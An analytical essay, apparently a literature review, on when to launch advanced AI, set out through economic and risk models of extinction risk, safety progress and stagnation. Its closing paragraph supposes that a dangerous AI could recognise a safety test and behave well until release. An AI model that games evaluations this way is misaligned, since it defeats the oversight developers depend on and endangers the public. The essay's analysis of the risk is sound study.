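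In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. How well the description fits depends on the level of risk. If AI risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic timing model favours launching as soon as possible. At a starting risk of 80%, it favours waiting 13.8 years, far longer than any AI company has proposed.

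### Lost income

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI by how much it raises consumption. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones describes a planner who must decide how long to keep using AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that people today value a year of life as much as six years' worth of consumption. Another year of AI gives them 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything, which is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people value safety more as they become richer, so they eventually reach that point and stop accepting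 the risk.

How soon they reach it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich people already are. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total welfare has a ceiling.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
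| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

Of two people who agree about what AI can do and how dangerous it is, one could therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction while the other accepts almost none.

Jones finds that the planner will accept far more risk if AI also lowers the death rate. In the illustration with γ = 2, even unlimited consumption would make life only one-sixth better than today, which would justify a single gamble with at most a 14% risk of extinction. If AI also doubled life expectancy, the limit would rise to 57%. The extra years are the same kind of good as the years at risk, so they do not lose value the way extra consumption does. This explains most of the difference between Bostrom's high tolerance for risk and the low tolerance of economists who consider only income.

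Houlden (2024), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and safety progress from pausing or investing. If people would become rich anyway, AI benefits them less. Safety progress makes AI more attractive, but it may not reduce total risk. Suppose a pause halves the yearly risk in the illustration from 1% to 0.5%. With γ = 2, the planner then uses AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk of extinction rises slightly, from 4.4% to 5.3%. The pause is still valuable, because consumption triples instead of rising by 57%, and the net benefit of AI almost quadruples. A planner who cared only about survival would not use AI at all in this example, because it brings wealth but no protection from other dangers.

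### How much risk a planner would accept for faster growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their model, the economy grows 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. If AI takes over economic decisions and pursues human welfare, growth could reach 20–30% a year, roughly the historical growth rate of computing power, but everyone dies if its goals are wrong.

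In the paper's preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and growth with AI is 30%. The planner would then build AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. At γ = 1 the limit rises to 45%, and at γ = 0.7 the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

Patient planners accept a higher risk of immediate extinction because they give more weight to the long boom that follows success. At γ = 1, a planner with a discount rate of 1% would accept a 69% risk, while one with a rate of 5% would accept only 34%. But patient planners are more cautious about a catastrophe that comes later. If AI were certain to end humanity eventually, the planner with the 1% rate would accept it only if the end came at least 85 years after the takeover, compared with 30 years for the planner with the 5% rate.

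The figure of 0.28% depends on how far today's consumption is assumed to be above subsistence. In the model, welfare is zero at the minimum consumption needed for subsistence, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. This is roughly the ratio for a rich country if subsistence is set at one dollar a year. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing left to gain from growth when γ is above 1. If subsistence were instead set at about $1,000 a year, today's consumption would be 47 times subsistence, and the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 would be about 9%.

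Growiec and Prettner compare building AI with never building it. The next table adds the option of waiting, with AI risk starting at 30% and falling by 10% a year as in the worked example. It uses their preferred discount and growth rates and leaves out the stagnation hazard.

| γ | Highest risk accepted, at 47,000 times subsistence | Best delay | Highest risk accepted, at 47 times subsistence | Best delay |
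|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10 years | 68% | 6.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 61 years | 9% | 25 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 128 years | 1.2% | 49 years |

Even in the top row, where the planner would rather build AI today at a 30% risk than never build it, waiting several years is better still. At 47,000 times subsistence, the loss from the first year of waiting is equivalent to about half a percentage point of added risk, while safety progress lowers the risk by 3 points. At γ = 1.5 or above, the first year of waiting is beneficial even without safety progress, because people value another year of an already good life before facing the risk more than the growth they postpone.

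Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, at γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because the economy grows at 30% a year, this would put consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise be. Alternatively, the planner would accept a delay of about eight years to remove the same risk entirely. At γ = 1.5, the planner would accept a delay of any length.

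Growiec and Prettner warn that the people who decide may be far less cautious than the planner. A few political leaders and company heads could make the choice for everyone, and their careers suggest an unusual willingness to take risks. The model also uses a single parameter, γ, for both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone consumption, although these attitudes may differ in real people.

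The main calculations leave out any reduction in ordinary deaths, which is the dominant benefit in Bostrom's paper. They also leave out the possibility that AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner accept that including these benefits would make AI more attractive, but point out that AI might equally increase the risk of such catastrophes, for example by designing pathogens.

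They think humanity would survive for at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps a factor of 10 to 100. If the natural figure is 300,000 years, the hazard with these weapons is between 0.003% and 0.03% a year, close to the estimates of existing dangers discussed earlier. A hazard of that size would make little difference to a planner who discounts the future at 3% a year.

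## Which parameter values favour haste

For a planner who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, the decision to build AI now or wait depends on the stagnation hazard λ, the AI failure risk q and the rate of safety progress k. Under the break-even rule, further delay lowers the chance of survival once q falls below λ/(λ + k). The table shows this threshold for each estimate of λ and, for comparison, for a much higher hazard.

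| Stagnation hazard (λ) | Build at once if AI risk is below this, with safety progress of 10% a year | The same, with safety progress of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% a year (McAleese's state risks) | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.037% a year (the same plus engineered pandemics) | 0.35% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% a year (worked example) | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.165% a year (Beckstead) | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1% a year | 9% | 50% |

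Estimates of AI risk are mostly above these thresholds. McAleese cites one survey in which experts gave human-level machine intelligence an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and another in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Ord's estimate for this century is 10%. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, all three figures favour waiting at every hazard in the table except 1% a year, where a 5% risk is low enough to favour building at once.

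With safety progress of 1% a year, the answer depends on the estimates of AI risk and the stagnation hazard. At Beckstead's hazard of 0.165%, an 18% risk still favours waiting, but a 10% risk favours building. At a hazard of 0.1%, a 10% risk favours waiting. A 5% risk favours building at both hazards. Haste can therefore be right at hazards that people have estimated, but only if AI is already fairly safe and more time would do little to make it safer.

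### Why the longest delays come from slow progress

Faster safety progress has two opposite effects on the length of the best delay. Each year of waiting reduces risk more, so it is worth waiting until the risk is lower, but the risk also reaches that lower level sooner. The next table shows the combined effect for a starting risk of 30% and a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | k | Risk at which to build | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome |
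|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 50% | none | 70% |
| 0.7% | 0.007 | 12.5% | 125 years | 77% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 9% | 119 years | 81% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.9% | 33 years | 96% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.14% | 8 years | 99% |

Waiting is worthwhile only if progress reaches about 0.23% a year. At that rate the best delay is already decades long, because research takes that long to remove even a few points of risk. The best delay peaks at about 125 years, when progress is 0.7% a year. At higher rates it is shorter because the work finishes sooner.

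In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 80% and no discounting, the best delay for people now alive is zero if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 14.3 years if it falls by 1%, 13.8 years if it falls by 10% and 4.6 years if it falls by 50%.

The length of a delay is a poor guide to its value. The 8-year delay raises the chance of a good outcome by 29 percentage points, but the 125-year delay raises it by only 7 because stagnation cancels much of what the research achieves.

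Someone who favours haste because alignment research is slow therefore has to believe that it is extremely slow. Even with safety progress of only 1% a year, the best delay under the rule is 119 years. But if each year of waiting also carries a 0.5% chance that humanity abandons AI forever, and this counts as a total loss, the effective hazard is 0.6% a year and the best delay drops to zero. With safety progress of 10% a year, the same chance of abandonment only shortens the best delay from 33 years to about 16.

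### Four routes to haste

In the worked example, the first year of waiting removes 3 points of AI risk and loses 0.07 points to stagnation, which favours delay. Four changes could reverse that result.

A high stagnation hazard would favour haste, but it would have to be about 4.5% a year, 45 times the value in the example. A hazard that high would also be a reason to reduce it by other means. McAleese recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies such as synthetic biology while speeding up protective ones. If that worked, humanity could take longer to develop AI without facing those other dangers first.

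Haste is also favoured if AI is already safe. In the example, building at once is right if the risk is below 0.94%, though the decision then makes very little difference. At a risk of 0.5%, an unnecessary ten-year delay would lower the chance of a good outcome by about 0.7 percentage points.

Haste is also right if safety work barely benefits from extra time. Beckstead considers this possibility in *Differential technological development*, the 2015 Open Philanthropy post that contains his model. In this scenario, advanced AI is so distant, and the returns to preparation diminish so much, that the world would be almost as well prepared if AI arrived earlier. This is more plausible for AI that arrives after decades of preparation than for AI that arrives soon.

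Finally, a delay might backfire by letting a careless rival launch first or by becoming permanent. If permanent abandonment is a total loss, a chance of this of about 4.4% a year is enough to justify building immediately in the worked example. Beckstead also suggests that developers were especially likely to put safety first in the relatively stable and peaceful world of 2015. A delay that pushed the launch into a period of conflict could raise q. Most of these dangers depend on how a delay is organised, so they may count against some kinds of pause but not others.

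Several parameter values can together favour haste even if none of them is extreme. Suppose that the hazard is Beckstead's 0.165% a year, AI risk is 10%, and safety progress reduces that risk by 1% a year. Another year of waiting then removes 0.1 percentage points of AI risk but adds about 0.15 points of other risk, so building at once is right. Each of the three figures is within the range that people have proposed.

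### Where the participants in the debate stand

Thiel gives no probabilities, so placing him requires some inference. Since his interview with Douthat, he has argued at a festival in Colorado that decades of technological stagnation have made Western politics less stable, as Walters (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. Adevărul's *Occidentul nu moare de prea multă tehnologie. Ci de prea puțin viitor*, a Romanian commentary on his conversation with the publisher Mathias Döpfner, explains the reasoning. When an economy stops growing, people see politics as a fight in which one group's gain is another's loss. The commentary treats this as a hypothesis, since migration, social media and distrust of institutions also divide people.

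This suggests that Thiel assumes a high λ, but political instability adds to λ only if it might end in permanent catastrophe. If instability made a civilisation-ending nuclear war a hundred times as likely as Ord estimates, it would add about 0.1% a year, far below the 4.5% needed to justify an immediate launch at an AI risk of 30%.

Thiel's other fears fit the fourth route better. According to Walters, he objects that Pope Leo XIV's call for AI regulation might influence Americans but not people in China, so it would slow only one side of the race. He has also argued that the Antichrist could be a world government that takes power by promising protection from threats such as AI. The Daily Beast's *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’* reports his view that the message that resonates politically today is "We need to stop science." These remarks imply a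 substantial chance that a delay would help a rival or never end. Those dangers would exist even in a fast-growing economy, so much of his case for haste does not depend on stagnation.

The table compares his position with the others.

| Position | Stagnation hazard | AI failure risk today | Effect of waiting | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | High (inferred) | Not stated | May help rivals or become permanent (inferred) | Build soon, if the dangers of delay are large enough |
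| Binder | 0.1% a year (illustration) | Not stated | Risk falls by 10% a year (illustration) | Wait until the risk is about 0.9% |
| Beckstead | 0.165% a year (from a survey) | 5% (from a survey) | Risk halves in 20 years (example) | Wait about 3 years |
| McAleese | 0.003% a year | 50% | Risk falls by 1 point a year | Wait about 50 years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not stated | 95% or more (inferred) | Slow improvement over a very long delay (inferred) | Wait as long as research makes any real progress |

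Beckstead's example is so close to break-even that small changes can reverse its conclusion. At his hazard and rate of progress, delay is worthwhile only if the AI risk is above about 4.5%. A starting risk of 4% instead of 5% would therefore favour building at once, while a stagnation hazard of 0.1% instead of 0.165% would lengthen the best delay from 3 years to about 17.

Whether to speed up AI depends on how much the risk changes with each year of waiting. McAleese compares total risks instead, and thinks that the risks of other new technologies might justify speeding up AI if together they exceeded the risk from AI. If the 8% he attributes to these technologies is spread over a century, a year of delay adds less than 0.05 percentage points of risk, given his AI risk of 50%. Even if the whole 8% fell in the next ten years, a year of delay would add only about 0.44 points, less than half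 of the one point that he expects a year of alignment research to remove. His figures therefore favour delay more clearly than he concludes.

At the level of danger that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, almost any safety progress justifies waiting. Bostrom, who counts ordinary deaths and generally favours short delays, reaches a similar result. In his basic timing model, if the risk is 99% and there is no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

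He also mentions people who think a one-in-ten risk would justify an indefinite moratorium. The break-even rule supports a long but finite delay at that level of risk. With a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 22 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and about 10 years if it removes 1%.

### Averaging over uncertainty

A planner who is unsure which of these positions is right can work out the yearly fall in AI risk and the yearly loss from waiting under each position, then weight them by how likely that position is to be right.

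If there is a 50% chance that waiting does not make AI safer, the expected benefit of the first year of delay in the worked example falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5. That is still about twenty times the 0.07 points lost to stagnation. Delaying for the first year would be wrong only if the chance that it helped were below about 2.3%.

A planner who thinks progress is equally likely to be 0% or 10% a year has to average the resulting falls in q, not the two rates. Because research does nothing in half of the cases, the expected risk can never fall below 15%, and the best fixed delay is about 28 years. Averaging the rates would imply steady progress of 5% a year and a delay of about 54 years.

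The possibility that delay would make AI more dangerous weakens the case for waiting more than the possibility that delay would have no effect. If there is a 50% chance that the first year of delay removes 3 points of risk and a 50% chance that it adds 3 points, the expected benefit is zero, so the planner should build now.

Uncertainty about stagnation has the same effect at first. If there is a 10% chance that the hazard is 5% a year and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%, the average is 0.59%, and the first year of waiting loses about 0.4 points. Survival is then evidence that the hazard is low. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the probability of the high hazard would fall from 10% to about 2.5%. A small chance of extreme danger therefore matters more in the first years of a delay than in later ones.

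### The value of keeping the choice open

A developer who waits this year can still launch next year, and may by then benefit from a discovery that nobody can predict. Launching a system that destroys civilisation would permanently remove that chance.

For example, suppose AI risk is 30% and safety research normally achieves nothing, but each year there is a 2% chance of a breakthrough that cuts the risk to 5%. Launching now has a 70% chance of a good outcome. Waiting for the breakthrough raises that to about 90%, even after allowing for a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year. The chance of no progress in the first ten years is still 82%, so a decade of failure would be weak evidence that waiting was pointless. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a breakthrough is above about 0.28%.

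Being able to stop waiting also helps, but only slightly when the hazard from stagnation is low, because waiting too long then does little harm. For the planner who sees a 50% chance that research does nothing, the best fixed delay gives about an 82% chance of a good outcome. If the planner could find out after five years whether research was working, and launch immediately if it was not, that chance would rise by less than one percentage point.

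All of this assumes the planner can still launch later. A permanent ban would remove that option, and a rival's failed launch would remove it for everyone. A pause with clear conditions for ending it therefore keeps more of the value of waiting than an open-ended ban.

### Bostrom's model of safety testing

In Bostrom's model, the developer chooses a policy instead of a launch date. The developer launches if tests make the system look safe enough, and otherwise keeps working on it. The system's true risk is unknown, and the developer initially considers seven values equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which average 50%. His published results imply that when AGI is still some years away, ordinary research lowers all seven values before testing starts.

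Once AGI exists, safety work follows the same schedule as in Bostrom's earlier model. The developer runs a test each time this work reduces the risk by another 20%. He assumes that a system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time. The developer then updates the probabilities of the seven values using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

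If AGI is available now, the average risk falls from 50% to 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Bostrom notes that such tests can identify terrible systems but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Three passes would multiply the odds that the risk is 10% rather than 20% by only about 1.4.

The expected pause depends on how dangerous the system really is. If AGI is available now and ordinary safety research removes 5% of the risk each year, the pause averages 1.4 years for a system with a starting risk of 1%, 4.9 years at 50% and 8.9 years at 99%. If AGI arrives in 20 years and ordinary research removes 10% a year, the developer launches the safest systems immediately and waits an average of only 5.4 months before launching the most dangerous. By then, two decades of research have removed nearly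 90% of the original risk.

Bostrom measures the value of testing by comparing this policy with the best fixed pause for a developer who has the same initial uncertainty but runs no tests. Utility here is the welfare of people now alive, with discounting and moderate risk aversion.

| AGI arrives | Ordinary safety progress | Average pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
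|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% a year | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| Now | 10% a year | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| In 5 years | 5% a year | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| In 5 years | 10% a year | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| In 10 years | 5% a year | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
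| In 10 years | 10% a year | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| In 20 years | 5% a year | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| In 20 years | 10% a year | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing raises expected utility in all eight scenarios, but it lengthens the average pause in four and shortens it in the other four. The developer launches early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures, so whether testing lengthens the average pause depends on how long the developer would have waited without it.

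In the second scenario, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the average risk by 1.5 percentage points. Under Bostrom's assumptions, that is a good trade for people now alive. It would be a poor one on the impersonal view, because avoiding two years of stagnation at 0.1% a year gains less than 0.2 points. A planner who cared mainly about humanity's survival should use the same tests but require stronger evidence before launching.

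Bostrom says the gains are small partly because the tests are rare and each one reveals little. In the first scenario, his schedule implies tests after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years and 6 years, with the next at nearly 17 years. Tests become rare once safety progress slows, when a developer deciding whether to keep waiting would most need them. Real tests could be more frequent, and Bostrom adds that they could guide research towards the most serious problems.

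Real tests could also be less reliable. The model assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones, but a dangerous system that recognised a test might behave well until its release. If every system passed, passing would not be evidence of safety, but a developer who trusted the first result would still lower the estimated risk from 40% to 24% and might launch too early.
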